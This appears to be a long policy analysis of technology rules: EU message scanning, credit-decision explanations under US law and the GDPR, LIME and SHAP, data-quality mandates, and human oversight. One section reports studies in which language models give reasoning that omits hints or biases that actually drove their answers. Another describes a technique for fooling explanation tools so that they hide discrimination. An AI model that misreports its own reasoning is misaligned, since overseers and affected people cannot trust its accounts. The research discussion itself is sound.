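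The exclusion is now in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on users' devices. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026, but as of 5 December they had not agreed on the main points.

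### The British power

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can order a company to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. While Parliament was debating the bill, the *Open Letter from Security and Privacy Researchers* warned of "alarming misunderstandings and misconceptions" about how it would affect privacy and security technologies.

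In September 2023 the government told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only where technically feasible and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Many commentators took this as a retreat, but ministers denied that their policy had changed, and the power stayed in the bill.

The statement is ambiguous because "technically feasible" can mean two things. It is already feasible to install a scanner on a phone, but the researchers consider it impossible to scan encrypted messages without weakening their privacy. Accreditation won't resolve the ambiguity, because it tests accuracy, and even a very accurate scanner could have a list that someone can tamper with. Ofcom has to weigh privacy separately when it decides whether an order is proportionate. It began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024.

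The power to order development is best seen as a deliberate attempt to force better technology, since the government acknowledged that suitable technology might not exist. An order to scan encrypted messages would rest on a misconception if those issuing it assumed that scanning would not reduce users' privacy.

### How many errors are acceptable?

The Canadian Centre complains that the scientists call for an "acceptable" number of errors without naming one, and suspects that they mean zero. It points out that radar guns and airport scanners also make mistakes, and that society handles these with procedures instead of abandoning the machines. The complaint is justified, but the comparison is weaker. Many drivers speed, so a radar gun with a small error rate still catches mostly real offenders, while a classifier searching for something very rare may produce mostly false alarms.

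Child protection groups also argue from experience. Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023) states that false alarms have not flooded the police. That is good evidence about matching known images on unencrypted services, but weaker evidence about classifiers on every phone, which would check far more messages. The Commission adds that a new EU centre would review reports before they reached the police. This would protect innocent people from investigation, but someone would still see their private pictures.

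Independent testing could settle much of this. Researchers could measure false alarm rates on realistic samples of messages and test how easily an attacker can tamper with a scanner. Sexton accepts the need for transparency, human oversight and redress for false alarms, which gives the two sides a starting point for agreement. It is harder to test how many offenders would move to other apps. The Commission's experts expected technically skilled offenders to move, but noted that most of the abuse detected comes from people without those skills.

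Measurements would not settle how many innocent people's pictures a stranger may view to find one abused child. The Commission weighs a limited loss of privacy for many users against a grave violation of a smaller, more vulnerable group. The German Bar Association rejects any search without concrete suspicion and a judge's order, so its objection would apply even to a scanner that made no mistakes.

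## Can a model explain its decisions?

Someone whose family photograph a classifier reports to the police will want to know why, and so will someone whom a lender's model refuses a loan. Credit and privacy laws give people a right to some kind of explanation, but the word can mean at least four things. Suppose a bank's model turns down Mia Müller. The bank could tell her:

- how the model works in general, for example that it adds up points for income, savings and past repayments;
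- which inputs moved this decision, for example that her low savings cost her the most points;
- what change would have reversed it, for example that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more in savings;
- why the rule is justified, for example that people with few savings default more often and that it is fair to refuse them for it.

A bank may be able to give one of these kinds of explanation and not another. An engineer can try different inputs until one reverses a refusal, without understanding what happens inside the model. A bank that knows exactly how its model adds up points may still have no good argument for counting them that way.

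### What American lenders must tell people they refuse

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also entitled people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, closes their account or worsens its terms. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that applicants would learn how to improve their credit or correct a mistake.

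The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. But a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone. American law therefore requires lenders to disclose which inputs affected the decision, but the duty to give reasons does not require them to explain how the model works or justify its rule. The ban on discrimination partly covers whether the rule is justified.

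The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) covers lenders whose models are so complex that nobody can accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. Under the circular, lenders may not use a model if this means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own methods is no defence.

This circular contains no technical misconception, because it does not assume that every model can be explained. In a footnote, the CFPB warns that post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision, only approximate the model. Lenders must be able to validate these explanations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The agency recognized that some models may not be explainable in the way the law requires, and it chose to make lenders responsible for complying anyway.

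A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the regulation's sample form. The form has a checklist of common reasons, and a lender with an unusual model may be tempted to tick the nearest one. The CFPB said this is illegal if that reason is not the real one. If a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB cites a 2008 complaint in which the FTC alleged that the lender CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits for shopping at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

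Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it. This criticism is hard to support when applied to the checklist, because ticking "the closest identifiable factor" was already not enough under the regulation's own appendix. It is stronger when applied to the level of detail, because a lender that doesn't have to explain why a factor counted may reasonably be unsure how specifically it must describe that factor.

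Neither circular is in force today. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency said it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and makes compliance less burdensome. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not prioritise enforcing the withdrawn documents in the meantime. The agency criticised an opinion on bank fees in the notice but raised no objection to either circular.

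The National Consumer Law Center, an American non-profit, pointed out that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary had not changed, and advised lawyers to keep using the circulars' reasoning in court (NCLC, 2025). The duty to name the factors actually scored comes from the commentary, so a lender with a model that cannot be explained has the same legal problem as before, although the CFPB is less likely to raise it.

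### What people in Europe can demand

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. A dispute in Austria clarified what that means. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, which assesses creditworthiness automatically, had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was good, which gave her a particular reason to ask what had happened.

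In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell a customer about an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

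The court was right about algorithms, because a full list of a model's weights would be complete but useless to a mobile phone customer. The ruling covers the general procedure, the inputs and the change that would reverse the decision, but not the justification. However, the phrase "actually applied" raises the same difficulty as "actually considered" in America, because somebody has to establish what a complex model did with a person's data.

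The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for EU institutions, has a chapter headed "Interpretability and explainability as sine qua non". According to the summary, both "condition compliance" with every provision the document covers, including those on fairness, accuracy and security.

Taken literally, this is too strong. An institution doesn't need an explanation of a model to measure how often it makes mistakes, or whether it makes more of them for women than for men. It can test the model on examples with known answers, and the EDPS itself devotes an annex to metrics. Explanations are more useful for finding the cause of a problem that a test has revealed. The document is also milder than its chapter heading. The EDPS states that nobody should rely on the document as a set of compliance guidelines, and leaves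 each institution to judge how serious a risk is. A cautious lawyer could still read "sine qua non" as a ban on any model that nobody can explain.

### How LIME and SHAP work

On a traditional scorecard, each factor earns its own points, so a lender can read the reasons for a refusal from the card. The CFPB's commentary was evidently written with such scorecards in mind. One method it suggests is comparing the applicant's score for each factor with the average score for that factor. A neural network has no separate score for each factor, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known post-hoc methods, are meant to estimate such scores.

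Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It imitates the complex model with a simple one that only has to be roughly right for people similar to the applicant:

1. The software makes thousands of copies of the applicant's record and changes some of the values in each.
2. It runs every altered record through the model and notes the result.
3. It gives more weight to the records that are closest to the original.
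4. It fits a simple weighted sum to these results. The factors with the largest weights in the sum are the explanation.

Because the changes in the first step are random, two runs can give different explanations for the same refusal. The explanation can also change depending on what someone chooses to count as close.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee followed with SHAP in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. SHAP treats the inputs as the partners and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group.

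Suppose a model gives 10 extra points to people who have both a steady job and savings. The applicant has both, and nobody in the reference group has either. If we add the job first, nothing happens, and the savings then bring 10 points. If we add the savings first, the job brings the 10 points. Shapley's solution is to average over all possible orders, so each factor gets 5. For n inputs, the share of input i is

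φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have values from the reference group. The second bracket is the change in average output from adding input i to S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the job, S can be empty or contain only the savings. Each case has a weight of ½, and the differences are 0 and 10, so the sum is 5.

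The shares always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the group's average, so they look much like points on a scorecard. But calculating them exactly can take a lot of computation. With 30 inputs, the formula has more than 500 million sets for each input, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample, although some kinds of model have exact shortcuts. The software also has to fill in the values that are not in S. If it draws these independently of the applicant's other details, the model may have to score a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history.

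### One applicant, two main reasons

The choice of reference group can determine which reason for a decision ranks first, even in a very simple model. Suppose a lender's score is 2a + b, where a is income in tens of thousands of dollars and b is savings in thousands, each capped at 10. The pass mark is 22. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has $3,000 in savings scores 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, so the lender refuses.

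| Comparison group | Group average | Points behind on income | Points behind on savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | a = 4, b = 8 | 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 | 8 − 3 = 5 | Savings |
| Approved applicants | a = 7, b = 9 | 2 × (7 − 3) = 8 | 9 − 3 = 6 | Income |

For a model that only adds, SHAP gives exactly these numbers, with a minus sign because they lower the score. The model and the applicant are the same in both rows. The simplest form of LIME would not use either group and would report the weights 2 and 1, because it measures how steeply the score changes near the applicant rather than how far the applicant is behind other people.

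An American lender could use either row, because the CFPB accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The approved applicants in the example average 23 points, just above the pass mark. The commentary does not mention that the two comparisons can produce different reasons. With only two factors, a lender would probably list both, but if a model has fifty factors and the letter has room for four, the choice of comparison can affect whether a factor is listed.

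An applicant who hears that savings were the main problem may save another $7,000, which raises b to its maximum of 10. The score is then 16 and the lender refuses again. No amount of savings alone would have been enough, but the applicant would have qualified with an income of $95,000 (2 × 9.5 + 3 = 22).

An explanation of what would reverse the decision avoids this problem, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the new figures. But the lender still has to choose which changes to describe. An income of $60,000 with savings of $10,000 also reaches 22, as do many other combinations, and some are far more realistic for a given person than others.

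The demand for accurate reasons is therefore only partly technical. If a lender cites a factor the model never used, an engineer can prove the statement false. But an engineer cannot determine by measuring the model whether income or savings was the *principal* reason, because that depends on who the applicant is compared with.

### When the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, reports that 21 of the 25 data scientists interviewed said explanation methods often disagreed about the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of which contains records of German borrowers. The methods often disagreed about which features were most important, how those features ranked, or whether they raised or lowered the prediction. When shown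 conflicting explanations, many practitioners used improvised rules of thumb to choose between them.

Two methods can disagree without either being faulty, since they may be answering different questions, so a better test is to check what each one claims. In a 2022 study of models that predict credit card default, FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and researchers from Stanford tested tools from seven companies as well as open-source methods. They checked whether changing the features a tool named altered the predicted risk. Some tools did well even on complex models, others did not, and much depended on how people used them. Lenders can therefore meet the CFPB's demand that they validate their explanations, at least for the question of which inputs matter.

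All of this assumes that the lender wants to know how its model makes decisions. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest lender could hide discrimination. Both methods query the model with artificial records, many of which don't resemble real people's. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the artificial records, then built a system that applied a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to everything else. In the test with German borrowers, the biased rule decided by gender, but the explanations often pointed to an innocent factor. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

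In their 2022 paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argue that a company can produce an explanation that suits it without cheating. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a company that has to justify a decision to someone who might sue wants a convenient one, and it chooses the method, the settings and the reference group. Nobody can show that it chose wrongly, because there is no true explanation to compare the result with. The person affected has no access to the model, and an authority with access could test the model for discrimination directly.

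The example of income and savings supports most of this argument. A lender that would rather not advertise its income requirement can compare refused applicants with all applicants. But the last step of the argument goes too far. An authority will never look into most refusals, and an applicant may learn even from a convenient explanation that the lender has the wrong figure for their savings. Correcting such mistakes was one of Congress's purposes, and whether savings come first or second on the list hardly matters for that.

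### When a language model states its own reasons

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, so a lender that used one to read applications could paste the model's reasoning into the refusal letter instead of using these methods. But that reasoning is also model output, and it may not describe what produced the decision. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it describes what produced the decision.

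A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the sum while another computes its last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method is correct and matches explanations in the training data, but the model had not used it.

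Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often something similar happens with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

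The same model did much better in other tests. In a 2025 study without planted hints, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both and invented arguments to fit. They found this in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2025 that when a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, its reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint.

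That last result is reassuring for difficult calculations, and less so for decisions about people. A model needs no written working to be swayed by a name. Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks tested this in 2025 by giving language models job applications that differed in names suggesting race or gender. In realistic settings the models favoured some groups over others, yet their written reasoning showed no sign of it. (The favoured groups were Black and female candidates, so a lender could not predict the direction of such a bias from the usual stereotypes either.)

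Companies have since replaced these models, and the percentages will have changed. A lender can run its own test instead of relying on them, by changing the name, income or postcode in an application, running it many times, and checking whether the decision changes. American law would require something like this, because the reasons in the letter must be factors the lender actually considered, and a plausible explanation from the model is not evidence that they were.

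### Do the rules demand the impossible?

A more fundamental objection is that no simple explanation of a complex model can be fully accurate. Rao (2025) sets out to prove this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, which defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the same job. If a short program gave the same answer as the model for every input, the model would itself be simple by this measure. An explanation much simpler than the model must therefore give a different answer for some inputs.

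The argument is sound, though it follows almost directly from the definitions. Rao uses it to derive a trilemma for regulators, who cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. The trilemma depends heavily on what counts as negligible, because Rao's basic result guarantees only that the explanation is wrong for at least one combination of inputs, which could be one that no applicant will ever have.

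Rao also shows that imitating a model everywhere can become exponentially harder as the number of inputs grows. If we divide each input into ten ranges, two inputs have 100 combinations and ten inputs have 10 billion. Explaining a single decision is much easier, because the imitation only has to be right for people close to the applicant. Rao's proof of this works when those people are very close, since the model then gives them all nearly the same score and one number describes them well enough. The proof has a gap for larger neighbourhoods, because it relies on a program that returns the right score for each small region, but it doesn't count the space needed to store those scores.

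The valid part of the proof also reveals a weakness in the definition. "People very similar to you score about 9" imitates the lender's model simply and accurately near our applicant, but it explains nothing. The applicant may have needed to hear "your income was too low," which does not imitate any model.

No rule discussed above requires what Rao proves impossible. The CFPB expects about four reasons and no account of how they affected the decision, and the CJEU rejected the complete algorithm as an answer. Rao names other rules that might conflict with the theorems, including Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on banks' models and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices. But as Rao quotes it, Article 13 requires "sufficient transparency", which is well short of perfect transparency, and Rao calls its demands only "potentially contradictory".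 The theorems would refute a rule that demanded "full explainability" with no error, but Rao does not quote such a rule.

The paper's practical advice is more valuable than its trilemma. Rao recommends that regulators specify how much error they will tolerate in an explanation, and for what purpose. The CFPB didn't do this when it told lenders to validate their post-hoc explanations. A lender whose tool identified the right factors for 95 per cent of refused applicants could not have known whether that was good enough.

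### Readable models, and reasons without mechanisms

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should make important decisions with models that are simple enough to read, rather than try to explain complex ones. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* makes Rao's main point without the mathematics: an explanation that always matched the model would be the model, so any simpler one is sometimes wrong. Readable models can be as accurate as complex ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or age. In a 2018 competition, the credit scoring company FICO asked teams to build a complex model of home equity loans and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, and it was about as accurate as the complex ones.

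This is a strong argument in lending, where some companies already prefer simpler models. It is weaker for photographs or free text, where the inputs are millions of pixels or fragments of words and nobody has built a readable model that performs as well. Using a readable model also doesn't settle which reason comes first. The score 2a + b is about as readable as a model can get, and it still had two main reasons. A lender can, however, publish such a model's formula and pass mark. Applicants could then work out what would get them approved, though the lender may object that this gives away a trade secret or helps people game the score.

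Defenders of the existing rules can answer that the rules require reasons, not mechanisms. When a loan officer refuses an application, nobody has to explain what happened in the officer's brain. The CFPB requires only that the reasons relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer reviewed. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell took a similar view of the GDPR in 2017. They proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted, which a company can find out without examining the model's internal workings. The CJEU has since suggested much the same.

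This is the better reading of the law, and it answers most of the argument from formal limits. Companies still have to do the technical work, because the word "actually" makes each stated reason a factual claim about the model. If the model never used the applicant's savings, savings were not a reason for the refusal, even if they sound like a sensible one. A lender can check by changing the savings figure and running the model again. Testing cannot determine which group the applicant should be compared with, so a regulator that wants all lenders to rank their reasons in the same way would have to prescribe the comparison group.

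## Can data be free of errors, and can people catch the mistakes that remain?

A lender can report exactly which inputs its model used and still wrongly refuse an applicant if the records behind the model are wrong. Lawmakers have tried to prevent such mistakes by requiring developers to train on correct data, and to catch the rest by requiring a person to oversee the output. In their strictest form, both requirements assume that somebody can remove all error.

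### "Free of errors and complete"

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 10 of the draft required the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". (Developers use validation data to compare versions of a model and testing data to evaluate the finished one.) A company that broke this rule could have been fined up to €30 million or 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, the same as for using a prohibited kind of AI.

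The final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, is milder. Data must be "sufficiently representative", but it has to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible" for the system's purpose. An explanatory paragraph, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, applies the same standard to labels.

A label is the answer that comes with a training example, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. Wrong labels, which engineers call label noise, can come from tired or careless annotators or from cases that are hard to judge. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test datasets. More checking lowers the figure, but often the only way to check a label is to ask another expert, who may disagree with the first.

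The Spanish data protection authority and the EDPS explained in their list of misunderstandings that a large dataset can tolerate random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of scans with a certain shadow show a tumour. If annotators get a random tenth of all labels wrong, 82 per cent of these scans will still be labelled "tumour" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the model will learn that the shadow usually means cancer. If annotators instead miss six in ten tumours in women but make no other errors, only 36 per cent of the women's scans with the shadow will be labelled "tumour" (0.9 × 0.4), and the model will learn that the shadow is usually harmless in women.

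The second dataset is far more dangerous, yet it may contain far fewer errors. If 2 per cent of all scans show a tumour and half of those scans are of women, only 0.6 per cent of the second dataset's labels are wrong, compared with 10 per cent in the first. Under a rule that counts errors, the second dataset would therefore rank as the better one.

Noise in the test data causes a different problem, because it distorts the measured error rate. If 5 per cent of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect model will appear to be wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a model that is actually wrong 2 per cent of the time will appear to be wrong 6.8 per cent of the time. Developers with a limited budget may therefore do more good by checking a small test set very carefully than by cleaning millions of training examples.

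### Complete for whom, and when?

An engineer can check whether data are "complete" if the word means, for instance, that no record has an empty field or that the data include patients of every age group. But completeness is not a coherent target if it means describing a whole population, because the population changes. Even if a bank recorded every borrower in the country on 1 January, its data would be out of date by February, when some borrowers would have lost their jobs and other people would have applied for their first loan. The bank will also use its model to assess next year's applicants, and nobody has data on them yet.

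Some of the missing data will never exist. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. A random sample can also miss rare cases. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a sample of 50,000 patients has about a 61 per cent chance of containing nobody who has it. A developer can look for such patients deliberately, but the dataset then contains too many of them to be representative. The GDPR also restricts what data is available, because companies may collect only the personal data they need and people can have theirs erased.

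Taken literally, the 2021 wording was a factual error, since specialists already knew that no large dataset was free of errors. The Commission probably did not mean it literally. A recital in the same draft asked for data that were "sufficiently" relevant, representative, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. But companies would have had to plan for the article, because breaching it carried the fine, and they could not tell from its wording how much cleaning was enough.

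Business groups objected within months. SBS (2021), which represents small firms in standard-setting, called the requirement hard to define and unrealistic. DOT Europe (2021), a lobby group for internet companies, warned against "impractical provisions on training datasets". That October, ten trade and policy groups called error-free, complete data "an impossible standard" and asked for "best efforts" or "industry standards" instead (ZPP, *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act*, 2021).

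The groups, which included an association of delivery platforms, had obvious interests. In the same letter they opposed giving authorities access to source code and questioned whether software that assigns tasks to workers should count as high-risk. Still, they were right about the data. "Best efforts" is close to the phrase that became law, but this doesn't prove the letter caused the change. The national governments had put "to the best extent possible" into their own version of the Act by December 2022, and could have reached the same conclusion on their own.

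### China's draft and its retreat

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), set out a similar requirement for language models in a draft released in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The final version followed in July and is available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

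| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Bad output that comes to light | Filter it, and within three months prevent it from recurring, for example by further training | Stop and remove illegal content, make corrections, for example by further training, and report it; no three-month limit |
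| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products | Services to the public only |

A language model learns from novels, jokes, outdated textbooks and arguments, and much of this text is false or makes no factual claim. Some falsehoods are useful, because a model must be trained on examples of fraudulent e-mails to recognise them. The draft's four qualities also conflict with one another, because a diverse collection of opinions on a disputed question will include some that are wrong.

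Even perfectly true data would not guarantee true output, because a model can combine patterns from accurate texts into a false statement, much as ChatGPT invented the murder accusation against the man in Norway. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the draft's standard for training data "potentially impossible" and true output "an unsolved technical problem" in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023).

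The three-month rule was more reasonable than it first appears, because it did not require anyone to train a new model from scratch. A few weeks of further training would count. The newsletter ChinaTalk calls the three months a grace period and interprets it as a sign that the authorities knew how hard such models are to control. The difficulty is the word "prevent", because even three more months of training would not eliminate a false claim entirely. If further training cuts the chance of a certain false claim from one answer in a hundred to one in 100,000, and users ask about the subject a million times a month, the claim will still appear about ten times a month.

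Chinese specialists said much of this at the time. According to *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an analysis by the German research institute MERICS, domestic AI experts called for major revisions to the clauses on truthful training data, and the final measures were among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. Sheehan describes a lively debate among scholars, companies and officials about how to control content without crushing a young industry.

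Chinese companies helped shape earlier AI rules too. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) attributes the country's first two sets of algorithm rules more to academics, journalists, company researchers and mid-level officials than to the top leadership. Technology companies persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, writes in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* that for compliance staff at Chinese companies, pushing back is "just part of the job". Ding adds that pushback also weakened a later security standard for generative AI. Its first version required developers to keep a blacklist of data sources, and later drafts dropped the requirement.

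Technical argument was probably not the only cause. MERICS points out that the government wanted Chinese companies to compete with OpenAI while American export controls were cutting off their supply of advanced chips, and strict rules would have made competing harder. Six other central bodies, including the science and industry ministries, also signed the final text, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Their signatures are weak evidence that they softened the wording, because the CAC had also published its two earlier drafts alone and added other signatories at the end.

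The new wording in Europe and China is achievable but hard to enforce. A provider that raises the share of accurate text in its training data from 90 to 91 per cent has "increased" its accuracy. "To the best extent possible" does not specify how much a company must spend on removing errors. An inspector could check whether a company had met a more specific duty, such as measuring the error rate in a random sample of labels, separately for data about men and women, and publishing the results.

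### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

If errors remain in the data, some will reach the output, and many laws rely on a person to catch them there. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, official guidance documents and other policies from around the world that address human oversight of government algorithms. They take three approaches:

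- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does, or give people rights against such decisions, often including a right to human review.
- Fourteen stress that a human decision-maker keeps discretion. Ten of these concern American tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", which generally means that reviewers can overrule the system, understand it and consider other information.

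Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and to check less carefully when using one. A doctor, for example, may overlook a tumour because the software raised no alarm, or may follow a wrong alarm that the scan contradicts. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output reduce the bias but do not eliminate it.

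Police officers in London judged the matches of a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant, and Green cites studies in which these decisions led to more detention and to harsher treatment of Black defendants than of white defendants with the same score.

Simple arithmetic shows why overruling a good system is risky. Suppose a model decides 2,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, while a reviewer working alone would get 15 per cent wrong. Assume their mistakes are unrelated and each case has only two possible answers.

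| | Model right (1,900 cases) | Model wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agrees with the model | 1,615 | 15 |
| Reviewer disagrees with the model | 285 | 85 |

The model and the reviewer disagree in 370 cases, and the reviewer is right in only 85 of them, or 23 per cent. A reviewer who always follows their own judgement would raise the number of errors from 100 to 300, while one who never objects would leave it at 100. Review helps only if the reviewer can pick out the disagreements in which they are more likely to be right than the model, for instance because they know something that isn't in the file.

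Some official advice makes this harder. The Article 29 Working Party and the ICO both warned that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as fully automated. They were trying to stop organisations from hiring people just to click "approve", which is a real danger. But the rate of agreement is a poor way to detect this, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system should agree with it nearly all the time.

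### What later experiments found

Experiments published since Green's review support the finding on automation bias, including among experts. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Real products should be wrong less often, which would give users even less reason to doubt them.

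In the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from descriptions of patients. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. This result is discouraging for legislators who expect explanations to make oversight work.

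The broadest evidence is mixed. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone when the AI was better.

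Green's conclusion is therefore too broad for systems that are weaker than their users. Green mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The conclusion holds up well for systems that an agency buys because they outperform its staff, and more and more systems fit that description as AI improves.

### Article 14 and systems that act by themselves

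Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them and intervene. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that the people in charge be able to "remain aware" of it. But the experiments Green cites suggest that awareness is not enough.

For systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition cameras, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This helps to the extent that they judge independently. If each person notices half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will notice three quarters, but if both trust the computer in the same cases, the second person adds nothing.

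These duties were to take full effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. But in May 2026 the EU's governments confirmed a compromise text that would change the timetable and some of the duties for high-risk systems, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).
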